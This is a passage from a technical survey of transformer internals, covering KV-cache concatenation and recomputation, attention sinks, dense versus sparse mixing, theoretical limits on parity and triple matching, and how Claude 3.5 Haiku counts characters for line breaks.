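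Yao and colleagues measure the damage at each token by the *KV deviation*, the absolute difference between its keys and values in the joined cache and those from normal processing:

$$\Delta_j^{l}=\bigl|\,KV_j^{l}-KV_j^{l,\text{full}}\,\bigr|$$

Here $l$ is the layer and $j$ the token position. If the deviation is zero at every token of a passage, the model could just as well have processed that passage alone. In the layer plotted for each of three models, about 10 to 15 percent of tokens had a much larger deviation than the rest. The tokens that deviated most in one layer also tended to deviate most in the next.

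CacheBlend uses this pattern to repair joined caches. It computes the first layer for all tokens and selects those with the largest deviations. In each later layer, it recomputes only the selected tokens, which can now attend to all the earlier text, and then narrows the selection slightly.

Yao and colleagues tested Mistral-7B, Yi-34B and Llama-70B on two sets of questions and two summarisation tasks, with six passages of 512 tokens in each prompt. Recomputing less than 15 percent of the tokens usually kept quality within 0.02 of normal processing, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the questions, scores were 0.1 to 0.2 higher than with joined caches that were not repaired. They add that joining caches without repair works well when the parts of a prompt have little to do with each other, as in prompt templates.

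They attribute the result to sparse attention between passages. Only a few tokens need information from earlier passages, but each of them may draw on all of those passages. An analyst who knew which tokens to recompute would therefore still not know which earlier tokens they depended on.

### Results by task and length

Six passages are a mild test, and *Fine-Tuning a KV Cache Concatenation-Aware Model or Recomputing KV Caches?* (Tachibana, Miyashita and Deguchi, 2026) used more. It tested Llama-3.1-8B on RULER, the set of long-text tests mentioned earlier, with inputs of up to 124,000 tokens. Most 4,000-token inputs contained about 8 passages, and most 124,000-token inputs contained about 250. The two question-answering tasks used shorter passages, so their inputs contained roughly three times as many. In the table, "full" means that passages could attend to earlier ones, and "none" means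 that they could not.

| Task | 4k, full | 4k, none | 124k, full | 124k, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding one planted fact | 100.0 | 98.7 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| Finding one fact among similar ones | 99.9 | 79.6 | 90.3 | 0.0 |
| Finding several values for one key | 100.0 | 43.0 | 95.6 | 0.0 |
| Answering several queries | 100.0 | 74.5 | 98.0 | 0.0 |
| Variable tracking | 100.0 | 31.8 | 74.5 | 0.0 |
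| Listing common words | 98.6 | 86.7 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Listing the most frequent words | 88.8 | 95.3 | 79.5 | 22.3 |
| SQuAD | 82.4 | 36.0 | 77.2 | 1.6 |
| HotpotQA | 63.4 | 28.0 | 47.4 | 1.0 |
| Average of 13 tests | 94.8 | 71.6 | 80.2 | 1.9 |

The first two rows each average three tests. At 4,000 tokens, the loss depends on the task. A planted fact lies in one passage, which the question's tokens can attend to directly, so the other passages hardly matter. In variable tracking, the text contains chains such as "X1 = 12345" and later "X2 = X1", and the model has to name every variable with a given value. If the two statements are in different passages and the model processes the second passage alone, the state at "X2" can't include the value of X1.

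The score on SQuAD fell by more than half, which is harder to explain this way because its answers come from a single paragraph. The score on listing the most frequent words even improved slightly without attention between passages.

### Why long inputs fail

At 124,000 tokens, nearly every score falls to zero, including the score for finding one planted fact. That fact makes sense without the other passages, and the model found it almost every time at 4,000 tokens. So missing content can't explain why this score drops, and the joined caches must disturb the model in some other way.

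One likely cause is repeated attention sinks. A normal prompt has one main sink at the start, but when a model processes each passage alone, the beginning of every passage becomes a sink. Suppose a head would normally give 0.8 of its attention to the first token and 0.2 to the planted fact. If there were eight passages, each starting with a token that scored as high as the original sink, the fact's weight would fall to 0.03. With 250 such passages it would be 0.001. The fact would then have almost no effect on the head's output, even though no passage depended on information in another.

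Tachibana and colleagues also tried two remedies. They fine-tuned a version of the model on a mixture of normal prompts and prompts whose passages could not attend to each other, and they used CacheBlend to recompute 15 percent of the tokens. They fine-tuned the "ordinary" model in the table on the same data with full attention only.

| Model and repair | Average, 4k | Average, 124k | One planted fact, 124k | Similar facts, 124k | Variable tracking, 124k |
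|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no repair | 71.6 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary, 15% recomputed | 84.0 | 47.0 | 93.3 | 22.1 | 35.0 |
| Fine-tuned for separate passages, no repair | 82.7 | 6.2 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Fine-tuned for separate passages, 15% recomputed | 86.5 | 56.7 | 98.3 | 35.8 | 57.1 |
| Fine-tuned for separate passages, full attention | 93.5 | 81.1 | 100.0 | 92.1 | 80.9 |

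Fine-tuning helped considerably at 4,000 tokens but hardly at all at 124,000. Unfamiliar input may still have caused the collapse, because the question-answering examples used for fine-tuning had only ten documents each, and a prompt with 250 separate passages was very different from them.

Recomputing 15 percent of the tokens restored most of the ability to find a single fact. Tachibana and colleagues found that recomputation mainly removes very large deviations at the sinks and at the separators they had put between passages. Yang, Leng and colleagues (2025) likewise report in *CacheClip* that the tokens CacheBlend selects tend to cluster at the beginnings of passages. Much of the recovery may therefore come from removing the extra sinks rather than from restoring essential links between passages. This also weakens Yao and colleagues' explanation, since a large deviation can mark a sink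 instead of a token that needs information from another passage.

Even with both remedies, variable tracking still scored 24 points below full attention, as one would expect if the passages depend on each other. But finding one fact among similar ones scored 56 points below, although the answer again lies in a single passage. Either the remedies leave much of the disturbance in place, or the model normally uses earlier passages to help tell similar facts apart, but the scores don't show which.

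Small contributions missing between passages may also add up. Eight passages form 28 pairs that can't interact, while 252 form 31,626. Tachibana and colleagues tested the effect of the number of passages by joining 16 documents into each passage while keeping the total length the same. For the version with both remedies, this narrowed the gap to full attention from 24.5 to 15.8 points. But larger passages both restore some of the missing attention and reduce the number of sinks, so either change could explain the narrower gap.

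### Questions with ten passages

A better estimate comes from four sets of questions in which each question has ten retrieved documents, as in the fine-tuning examples. Nothing is recomputed in these tests, and the last column shows results for the model that Tachibana and colleagues fine-tuned for separate passages.

| Questions | Full attention | Separate passages | Separate passages, fine-tuned |
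|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 79.5 | 42.0 | 68.8 |
| HotpotQA | 78.0 | 42.2 | 70.1 |
| Natural Questions | 62.6 | 41.9 | 57.1 |
| TriviaQA | 77.3 | 63.1 | 74.5 |

Fine-tuning recovered 71 to 80 percent of the loss without restoring any attention between passages. HotpotQA and Natural Questions were not in the fine-tuning data, so the recovery was not just the result of practice on the same questions. With ten passages, therefore, most of the original loss occurred because the model had not learned to handle text processed this way. The remaining loss was 8 to 11 points on the first two sets, which require facts from several documents, and 3 to 6 points on the other two. Weak but real coupling between passages would produce roughly this pattern.

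However, as with the retrained sparse models, fine-tuning shows only what a model can learn to do without, and the original may still have relied on it. The fine-tuned model may use the question's positions to combine facts that the original combined while processing the passages.

Yang and colleagues approached the same problem without fine-tuning the main model. One existing method, APE, puts the same opening text before every passage when it computes the caches, then keeps only one copy of that text. This removes the repeated sinks but restores no attention between passages. APE also adjusts how sharply attention concentrates. On two sets of multi-document questions, Qwen2.5-14B scored 38.3 and 45.3 with APE, and 41.1 and 44.1 with CacheBlend. So correcting the sinks and the sharpness worked about as well overall as CacheBlend's method of recomputing selected tokens. APE was much weaker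 at finding several values for one key when they were spread over different passages.

### Units within a passage

The repair experiments also show that a token can be too small a unit. Yang and colleagues planted the number 5663623 in a long text, and the tokenizer split it into several pieces. CacheBlend recomputed only some of these pieces, and the model answered "566362". On some tests, recomputing 30 to 70 percent of the tokens gave worse results than recomputing fewer. Yang and colleagues' own method therefore recomputes selected tokens only if a window of eight tokens contains enough of them.

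A short span is also less independent than a whole passage. Kim, Park and Yang (2026), in *CoinRAG*, stored the KV caches of 512-token passages and gave Qwen2-7B only the short spans most relevant to each question. When the model processed these spans alone instead of as part of their passages, its best scores on three sets of questions were 6.3, 4.9 and 3.9 points lower out of 100, even though the words were identical.

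The keys and values of a span therefore contain useful information about the surrounding text, such as whom a pronoun refers to. An analyst can discard the rest of the passage only after the model has processed it. Some of the difference may again come from unfamiliar input, because Kim and colleagues had fine-tuned the model on spans processed within their passages.

### Finding the blocks

So far, the boundaries have come from spaces between words or from whoever divided the documents. Feucht and colleagues tried to find them from the model's states. Their score for a sequence of tokens rises if the tokens lose information about each other between layers 1 and 9, and falls if they lose information about tokens outside the sequence. An algorithm then divides a text into the highest-scoring sequences that don't overlap.

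On 500 Wikipedia articles, this method produced about 1,800 different sequences for Llama 2-7B. Of these, 45 percent were multi-token words or names, but the method found under 2 percent of the multi-token words in the articles. For Llama 3-8B, only 5 percent of the sequences were words or names, although others were plausible units such as "gold medalists". The score can identify some blocks, but it can't yet divide a text reliably.

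*Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (Erel, Dünkel et al., 2025) uses a method much closer to Simon and Ando's. Each row of a head's attention matrix sums to one, so its weights can serve as the transition probabilities of a Markov chain over tokens. In models that process images, tokens from similar regions attend mostly to each other, so the chain stays among them for a long time before moving elsewhere, as happens within the pairs of the four-state example. Erel and colleagues call such groups *metastable*. A second eigenvalue close to 1 indicates that a head has them.

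They used this to separate objects from their backgrounds in 4,276 images, giving more weight to heads with a larger second eigenvalue and following the chain for two steps instead of one. This classified 84.1 percent of pixels correctly, against 83.1 percent for the best earlier method, though the earlier method did slightly better on how well the regions overlapped.

Erel and colleagues suggest that the approach could also be useful for language, but the causal mask in a decoder lets tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens. Because influence runs only one way, as in Fisher and Ando's arms races, the eigenvalues of the attention matrix are the weights that the tokens give to themselves. If three tokens give themselves weights of 1, 0.3 and 0.1, those are the eigenvalues, however the third token divides the rest of its attention. The first token can attend only to itself, so the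 chain can never leave it, and every other token that gives some attention to earlier text eventually leads there. The second eigenvalue therefore can't be used to identify groups of tokens unless the matrix is changed first, for example by counting attention between two tokens in both directions. Even then, the chain would leave out the residual stream and the content that attention moves.

Another approach is to choose meaningful spans in advance and test them. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay et al., 2025) looks for the components and connections behind a model's answers, and allows a component to matter at one place in the text but not at another. Prompts differ in length, so the seventh token may be part of a name in one and a verb in another. To make results comparable, Haklay and colleagues label spans by role, such as the subject of the sentence, and match them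 across prompts. This assumes that each labelled span works as a unit.

Sentences are a natural choice of block for models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Bogdan and colleagues stopped all later tokens from attending to one sentence and measured how much the model's predictions changed in each later sentence. This gives a table of couplings between sentences instead of tokens. Because no later token can attend to the chosen sentence, its information can't reach a distant sentence through one in between, as it could in some of the knockouts described earlier.

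Bogdan and colleagues found that a few sentences, typically those in which the model plans or reconsiders an earlier step, had an unusually large influence on the rest of its reasoning. But the attention test, which blocks attention to one sentence, keeps the later sentences as the model originally wrote them. If one of them repeats a result from the blocked sentence, the model can read it there, and the blocked sentence will seem unimportant. To avoid this, the researchers also replaced a sentence with a different one and had the model regenerate the rest of its reasoning many times.

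## Computation that mixes many positions at once

A model can find a planted fact through one strong attention connection and assemble a word through a few short ones. Other questions depend on nearly every position in a text, such as how often a name occurs, whether a row of switches has an odd number turned on, or whether any three entries in a ledger add up to zero. A computation involves *dense mixing* when its result depends on many positions and no small set of attention connections is enough to compute it.

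When a computation mixes many positions, single positions can't serve as separate blocks, but one summary of all of them sometimes can. In *additive* mixing, each position adds a little to a total, whatever the other positions hold. Counting, averaging over many examples, and majority voting, which compares the total with a threshold, all work this way. In *interactive* mixing, the effect of one position depends on what the others hold, and a rough total isn't enough to determine the answer.

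### The count and parity of eight bits

The row 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 has a count of four ones, so its parity (whether the count is odd or even) is even. Flipping the third bit to 0 reduces the count to three and makes the parity odd.

Changing the third bit from 1 to 0 lowers the count by one whatever the other bits are, but the direction in which it changes the parity depends on them. Here it turns even into odd, but if the second bit had been 1, it would have turned odd into even. Someone who knows seven of the eight bits knows the count to within one, but can only guess the parity.

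The row can be split into two blocks, 1 0 1 1 and 0 0 1 0, with counts of 3 and 1. Adding the counts gives the total, which determines the parity. If each count could be off by one, the total would be off by at most two, which hardly matters in a row of 1,000 bits, but the parity would be unreliable. Computing parity requires only one bit from each block, showing whether its count is odd. That bit has to be exactly right, and it depends on every bit in the block.

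When a computation combines many positions, experiments that change one position at a time can mislead. If the computation is a long average, as in the earlier example of a head that detects a text's language, every position looks unimportant, whereas if it is a parity, each position looks as if it decided the answer alone.

### Why one token matters less in a longer text

Hahn (2019) proved a result close to weak coupling for very long inputs in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*. In a transformer with softmax attention, changing any one symbol except the last in an input of length $n$ changes the final position's state by at most a constant divided by $n$. The proof assumes that the weights stay the same as the input grows and that the model's other operations are smooth enough that a small change in their input can't produce an arbitrarily large change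 in their output.

This is because fixed weights limit how far one attention score can exceed the others. If one position's scaled score is 10 higher than all the others, that position gets 96 percent of a head's attention among 1,000 positions, but only 2 percent among a million. The constant can therefore be so large that the limit has no practical effect at ordinary lengths, which is why a head can still copy a single name from 900 tokens back.

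In parity, two rows that differ in one bit need opposite answers, but the model's final states for them become almost identical as the rows get longer. Hahn shows that the model's predictions on such a task end up no better than chance. By the same argument, transformers are limited in how well they can match two kinds of nested brackets.

Hahn also has a stronger result for *hard attention*, in which each head reads only its highest-scoring position. Suitably fixing a small fraction of the input can capture the attention of all the heads, so that the output depends on at most a constant number of the remaining symbols, however many there are. Such a model can't compute parity for long rows. It can still check whether a row is all ones, because a single head can attend to a zero if there is one.

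The smoothness assumption matters. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) presents a hand-built softmax transformer that computes parity with perfect accuracy and uses layer normalisation to make its predictions arbitrarily confident. Layer normalisation divides a vector by the spread of its entries, so when the spread is tiny, it can magnify a difference of one part in a thousand into a large one.

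### Sensitive functions and fragile weights

So a transformer can represent parity, but training rarely finds a solution that works for long rows. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain this with the *average sensitivity* of a function. Write each bit as $-1$ or $+1$, and let $x^{\oplus i}$ be the row $x$ with bit $i$ flipped. The sensitivity at $x$ is

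$$s(f,x)=\frac14\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|f(x)-f(x^{\oplus i})\bigr|^2$$

and the average sensitivity is its mean over all possible rows. If the answer is also $-1$ or $+1$, the sum simply counts the bits whose flip would change it.

| Function | What it returns | 8 bits | 1,000 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | Whether the number of ones is odd | 8 | 1,000 |
| Majority | Whether more than half are ones | 2.2 | 25 |
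| First | The first bit | 1 | 1 |
| Mean | The average of all the bits | 0.125 | 0.001 |

The mean depends on as many positions as the parity does, but it has the lowest sensitivity in the table because each bit changes it so little. Sensitivity therefore distinguishes additive from interactive mixing better than a count of relevant positions would.

Hahn and Rofin prove that transformers with high sensitivity are fragile. Let $S_{\rho,n}$ be the mean squared change in the output, on inputs of length $n$, when one moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in a random direction. For a yes-or-no function,

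$$\lim_{\rho\to0}\,\liminf_{n\to\infty} S_{\rho,n}\;\ge\;\liminf_{n\to\infty}\frac{\mathrm{as}_n(f)}{n}\;-\;L\,e^{-\Omega(d)}$$

where $\mathrm{as}_n(f)$ is the average sensitivity, $L$ is the number of layers and $d$ is the width, which must be more than 12 times $L$. For parity, the right side is close to 1 in a wide model. That is as large a change as if every answer of $-1$ or $+1$ had collapsed to 0. For the other three functions, the first term goes to zero and the theorem predicts no such fragility.

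A transformer that computes parity on long inputs needs very large normalisation factors, which provide the magnification that Chiang and Cholak used. Small changes to the weights usually destroy these factors, so gradient descent has to find an isolated point among the possible weights.

Hahn and Rofin trained models on strings of 4 to 30 bits. The parity models' fragility rose steadily with length, while the other models' fragility was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. They also trained models on part of the table of a random function of ten bits. The models filled in the rest with a function that was less sensitive than the true one.

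The theorem doesn't rule out parity at any particular length, because it takes the limit of long inputs before the limit of small weight changes. Hahn and Rofin trained models that compute parity on 25 bits. The proof covers only transformers that have no causal mask and give a single answer, so its application to language models is still a conjecture.

Transformers can learn to combine information from a few positions and still do so accurately on much longer inputs. Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers*, trained decoders to find the parity of a few marked bits among many irrelevant ones. Models trained with up to 8 marked bits, in inputs of 20 to 50 tokens, were almost perfect on inputs of 500 tokens. When a test had more marked bits than any training example, accuracy fell quickly, even at the lengths used in training.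 Models trained with up to 10 or 12 marked bits did worse on long inputs as the number of marked bits rose.

Golowich and colleagues also prove that a rule learned on short inputs carries over to long ones if each answer depends on a fixed number $k$ of tokens. The proof is for an idealised attention that scores whole sets of $k$ tokens, and it assumes that the relevant tokens lie within a fixed distance of each other and that the irrelevant ones are random. The distance condition is unrealistic for ordinary text, but they show that it can be dropped if related tokens are given matching position labels.

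### Matching pairs and matching triples

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2023), in *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers*, asked what one attention layer can compute if the computation at each position is unlimited. The only remaining limit is how much information attention can carry between positions, which is roughly $mpH$ bits for $H$ heads of width $m$ and $p$-bit numbers.

In the *sparse averaging* task, each position holds a vector and a list of $q$ positions whose vectors it must average. One attention head can do this if its width grows roughly in proportion to $q$, but not if it is much narrower. The head needs this width because the lists are arbitrary. It can average over every position without the extra width by giving them all the same score.

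Their other tasks use numbers that wrap around at some value $M$, like hours on a clock. With $M=100$, suppose the input contains 20, 80, 45 and 35. The position holding 20 forms a pair with the one holding 80, since the two numbers sum to 100, and its query can match 80 directly. It also forms a triple with the positions holding 45 and 35, since 20, 45 and 35 sum to 100. But 45 is relevant only because 35 is also present, so no query can pick out 45 based on that number alone.

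Sanford and colleagues prove that a single head of width 3 can solve the pair task for inputs of any length $N$, with numerical precision that grows only with the logarithm of $M$. For triples, a single layer needs

$$mpH \;>\; \frac{c\,N}{\log\log N}$$

for some constant $c$, so its size has to grow almost in proportion to the input.

In the proof, two people each hold part of the layer's input and exchange bits to compute its output. If the layer could find triples, they could use it to check whether two yes-or-no lists both have a "yes" in the same place, exchanging only about as many bits as the attention heads carry. But this problem has long been known to require at least as many bits as a list has entries.

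The bound describes growth with input length and barely constrains current models at ordinary lengths. A layer with 32 heads of width 128 and 16-bit numbers has an $mpH$ of 65,536. Even if $c$ were 1, the theorem would rule out such a layer only for inputs of well over 100,000 tokens. The theorem also covers only one layer. Sanford and colleagues conjecture that deeper transformers have the same difficulty, but they have not proved it.

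Many triples in language don't cause this problem. A subject, verb and object usually stand close together, and a model can join two of them before adding the third. If two members of a triple must be neighbours, two layers with one narrow head each are enough. The first layer adds each number to the number next to it, and the second checks for a number that matches the sum. If all three lie within a short window, one layer whose width grows with the window is enough.

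Pairs are easy because their coupling is sparse, with each position needing only one partner, and averages are easy because one total can summarize a whole span. Neither shortcut works for general triples. Any value in a span might complete a triple with two later numbers, so a summary would have to record which values the span contains, and that record is about as long as the span.

### Three ways to move information

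Yu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *InfoFlow*, extend this kind of analysis to several layers, with a simplified model that tracks which input positions each state can draw on. Information can reach a position in three ways:

- *Retrieval of the top-scoring position* keeps a position's own content and adds that of the one position with the highest score in each head.
- *Global pooling* gathers content from the entire input.
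- *Pooling from fixed positions* uses places chosen by their number in the sequence, whatever they contain.

A small transformer trained to add the first three of ten inputs learned to give each of the three a weight of one third and ignore the rest.

For global pooling, a model needs about $\varepsilon^{1-Td/E}$ parameters to reach an error of $\varepsilon$, where $T$ is the number of tokens, $d$ is the number of values per token and $E$ is the width of the state. With two values per token, a width of 32 and an error of 0.01, this gives about a million parameters for 64 tokens and $10^{14}$ for 128. The formula covers the case where later steps may need to recover every token, so it greatly overstates the number of parameters needed for a plain average.

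An attention head can efficiently retrieve only the token with the highest score. Yu and colleagues prove that retrieving the token with the second- or third-highest score requires a number of parameters that grows exponentially with the length of the input.

Their framework predicts that no transformer of fixed size can search over triples efficiently as inputs grow. They tested this with two-layer models that had to find the three vectors whose sum was closest to zero. The normalised error, which is 0 for a perfect fit, exceeded 0.85 for 16 vectors and approached 1 for more than 32. Doubling the number of heads or the width made almost no difference.

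Searches over pairs were much easier. For inputs of 64 tokens and a target that combined $D$ such searches, models with $D$ heads in each of their two layers had errors of about 0.00001. Removing one head from either layer raised the error to between 0.001 and 0.01. These tasks are all synthetic, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how well their three categories describe real language models. Their framework covers only targets that depend on a fixed number of tokens, so it doesn't apply to parity or counting.

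### How a Claude model counts characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed example of additive mixing in a production model. It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to end a line in fixed-width text. The model receives no visual layout, so it has to add up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break and compare the sum with the width of earlier lines. In one example, the current line has 42 characters and the limit is 50. Adding "tin" would bring the line to 46, but "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so it needs a new line.

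Many heads in the early layers add up the token lengths, each contributing only part of the result. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the states at each character count from 1 to 150 and found that six dimensions captured 95 percent of the variation among these averages. The counts lie along a twisting curve within these six dimensions. A straight line would put neighbouring counts too close together to tell apart reliably, while a separate dimension for every count would use more dimensions than needed.

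Two interventions confirmed that the model uses this curve. Deleting the relevant dimensions in an early layer greatly affected the loss only where the next token was a line break. When the researchers replaced the part of the state that represented 42 characters with the average for another count, the model changed where it broke the line. The replacement was an average over many texts, so the specific words on those lines evidently didn't matter.

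So six numbers can stand in for the whole line, at least for this decision. This is aggregation in Simon and Ando's sense, over a span that may contain ten or more tokens. Other heads then compare two summaries, the count and the line width, instead of comparing all the tokens.

The summary is approximate. Classifiers that Gurnee and colleagues trained to read the count from the state were typically off by about five characters. That may be accurate enough to detect an approaching margin, but not to tell whether the count is odd or even. Some character sequences also draw the counting heads' attention and disrupt the count, so the summary doesn't always depend on length alone.

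It also has a limited range. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compared a model's states at layer 5 with an idealised helix, the shape of a coiled spring. The helix explained 69 percent of the variation for counts of 20 to 150 characters, but only 18 percent for counts of 20 to 300. The model sometimes broke lines 40 to 100 characters too early. Fine-tuning the model to follow the helix raised the variation explained to 93 percent for the shorter range and 34 percent for the longer one.

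### Keeping only the highest-scoring tokens

Methods that let each position attend to only a few others should work less well when the computation requires dense mixing. *MagicPIG* (Chen, Sadhukhan and colleagues, 2024) tested the most favourable version, in which each head attends to exactly the tokens with the highest attention weights. This worked well for finding planted facts in a long text. Accuracy fell sharply when the model had to list the most common words, because the evidence for a word's frequency is spread over the whole input.

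In some layers, the top 20 percent of tokens received only 70 to 80 percent of the attention. Chen and colleagues also found that attention sinks make the weights look more concentrated than they are, because the remaining attention is much more even.

One proposal is to choose tokens at random, with probabilities equal to their attention weights, and average the values of the chosen tokens. Suppose a head reads 1,000 positions. Ten have a weight of 0.02 each and a value of 1, and the other 990 each have a value of 0 and share the remaining weight of 0.8. The correct output is 0.2.

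| Positions read | Highest weights only | Random sample: average result | Random sample: typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

Selecting the positions with the largest attention weights systematically ignores the many small contributions, and reading ten times as many positions hardly helps. A random sample of positions gives an estimate that is correct on average and becomes more accurate as the sample grows.

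Chen and colleagues kept accuracy high with exact sampling while reading only about 32 distinct tokens out of 16,000. Exact sampling is impractical because it has to compute all the attention weights first. Their practical version, which approximates the sampling, still beat exact selection of the top tokens by up to 3 and 8 percentage points on the two word-frequency tasks. Across all 13 RULER tests at 16,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B scored 94.2 with full attention and 93.4 with sampling, which used about 4 percent of the computation. But they didn't use sampling in two layers, and those layers may have done some of the dense mixing.

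Sampling works because the positions in an average are interchangeable, so almost any fair sample of 32 tokens approximates the answer. Sampling would fail for parity, where missing even one bit leaves a guess no better than chance.

### Which tasks tolerate sparse attention

*The Sparse Frontier* (Nawrot, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of making attention sparse without retraining. It tested them on nine tasks, using Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. It classified the tasks by *scope*, which is how much of the text matters, and *dispersion*, which is how hard the relevant parts are to locate.

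| Type of task | Example | Share of attention kept when accuracy suffers |
|---|---|---|
| One question about one document | SQuAD | Little loss even at 1/20 |
| Several questions about separate facts | 16 questions about a long story | 1/5 to 1/10 |
| High scope | Chapters in which nobody bought anything | 1/2 to 1/3, for some methods |
| High dispersion | Variable tracking | 1/2 to 1/3, for some methods |

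Only the high-scope tasks are good evidence of dense mixing. To establish that nobody bought anything in a chapter, a model has to use the whole chapter. Variable tracking depends on a few statements, but the model can't identify the next relevant statement until it has processed the previous one. The coupling in variable tracking is therefore sparse, and the methods fail on it because they select the wrong tokens.

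Poor selection may explain some of the other losses. Methods that select whole blocks of text did better on several of the harder tasks, while methods that select individual tokens for the entire prompt did better at finding facts. During generation, a method that made a new selection for each token tolerated more sparsity than those that discarded tokens permanently. The percentages in the table are therefore upper limits on how many connections each task requires.

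Keeping only a small share of attention did less harm in longer texts. When the models kept one twentieth of their attention, the average relative loss was about 33 percent at 16,000 tokens, 26 percent at 32,000 and 20 percent at 64,000. But the same share is more tokens in a longer text. To hold the loss near 20 percent, a model had to read roughly 1,600 tokens per position in the shortest texts and 3,200 in the longest, so the number of tokens needed grew with length, though more slowly than the text did.

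### Could a sparse solution replace the dense one?

One reply is that dense attention patterns are mostly redundant, since the models that Draye and colleagues retrained predicted ordinary text almost as well with under half a percent of their connections. Golowich and colleagues have further evidence from ordinary text. They trained a model on 64-token texts, extended it to 128 tokens, and picked out the five most influential tokens in the more distant half. Adding those five to the nearest 64 improved the predictions about as much as adding the whole distant half.

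This somewhat favours the sparse side. Golowich and colleagues chose the five tokens by checking which ones raised the probability of the correct next token, which a model can't know in advance. The texts were also very short. Still, tokens chosen with one model helped another nearly as much, which suggests that the sparsity comes partly from the language itself.

The reply is convincing for tasks that need a few facts and for the average sentence, but an average can obscure poor performance on rare tasks. If dense mixing mattered for one token in a thousand and sparse attention raised the loss on those tokens by 3, the overall loss would rise by only 0.003. Draye and colleagues allowed their models a larger increase than that.

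For additive tasks, a sample of positions or a running total can replace most of the connections, but the answer still depends on the whole text. Parity depends on every bit, so every bit has to reach the final position, either directly or through other positions. For general triples, nobody has found an efficient sparse solution, and a conjecture by Sanford and colleagues implies that none exists.

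### Spreading the work over layers

A dense dependence doesn't require dense attention in any one layer. A model could compute the parity of the eight bits above in three layers if one position in each pair reads the other and the feed-forward sublayer works out the parity of the two values:

| Layer | Which positions read which | Results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 reads 1, 4 reads 3, 6 reads 5, 8 reads 7 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
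| 2 | 4 reads 2, 8 reads 6 | 1, 1 |
| 3 | 8 reads 4 | 0 (even) |

The last position reads from only three others, yet its final state depends on all eight bits. For 1,024 bits, the same method takes ten layers and 1,023 connections. With one head per layer, that is about 0.02 percent of the possible connections, a smaller share than in Draye and colleagues' sparse GPT-2. So a low percentage of open connections doesn't show that an answer depends on few positions. Cutting any one of the 1,023 connections would also reduce the answer to a guess.

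The number of layers has to grow with the logarithm of the input length, so a model with a fixed number of layers has too few for long enough inputs. Sanford and colleagues mention an earlier proof that transformers of roughly logarithmic depth can carry out any computation that reads symbols one by one and remembers only which of a fixed set of states it is in. Parity is the simplest interesting case, with two states. These constructions don't show that training would find such a solution.

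Extra layers can also reduce the number of parameters needed to search over pairs. Yu and colleagues consider the task of finding the two most nearly opposite vectors in a list. A single layer, which searches all the pairs at once, needs a number of parameters that grows exponentially with the length of the list. With two layers, each position first finds its own most opposite partner, and the final position then picks the most nearly opposite of these pairs.

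### Writing down intermediate steps

A language model can get around its limited depth by writing out intermediate results. For the row 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0, it could write the parity of the bits so far after each bit, giving 1 1 0 1 1 1 0 0. Each new entry can be computed from the previous entry and the next bit of the input. The final answer still depends on the whole row. For example, changing the third bit to 0 would change every entry from the third onward.

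Hahn and Rofin prove that when a model writes out the steps of a computation with a fixed set of states, the sensitivity of each step stays below a constant, however long the input. In this case, their theorem doesn't predict fragile weights. When they trained a model to write out the running parity, its weights remained robust for inputs of around 300 bits, ten times as long as the longest input in their direct parity experiments.

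Golowich and colleagues trained models to write the running parity after every bit, or only after every second, third or fourth bit, so that each written token depended on two to five earlier ones. All four versions were almost perfect at the lengths used in training. On longer inputs, the models that wrote the parity after every bit did best, even though they had to write the most tokens correctly. These models also learned position labels that matched each step to the right part of the input. Without such labels, writing out intermediate steps is often not enough for a model to handle longer inputs.

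Long chains are also prone to error. If each step is right 99.9 percent of the time, a chain of 1,000 steps has only about a 37 percent chance of having every step right.

The written parity exactly summarises everything before it, so an analyst can ignore the earlier bits and treat the dense problem as a series of small ones with two inputs each. Matching triples doesn't simplify this way, because no short running record is enough. A model could write down the sum of every pair and look for a number that completes the triple, so that each step needed only a few tokens, but a list of 1,000 numbers would take almost half a million steps.
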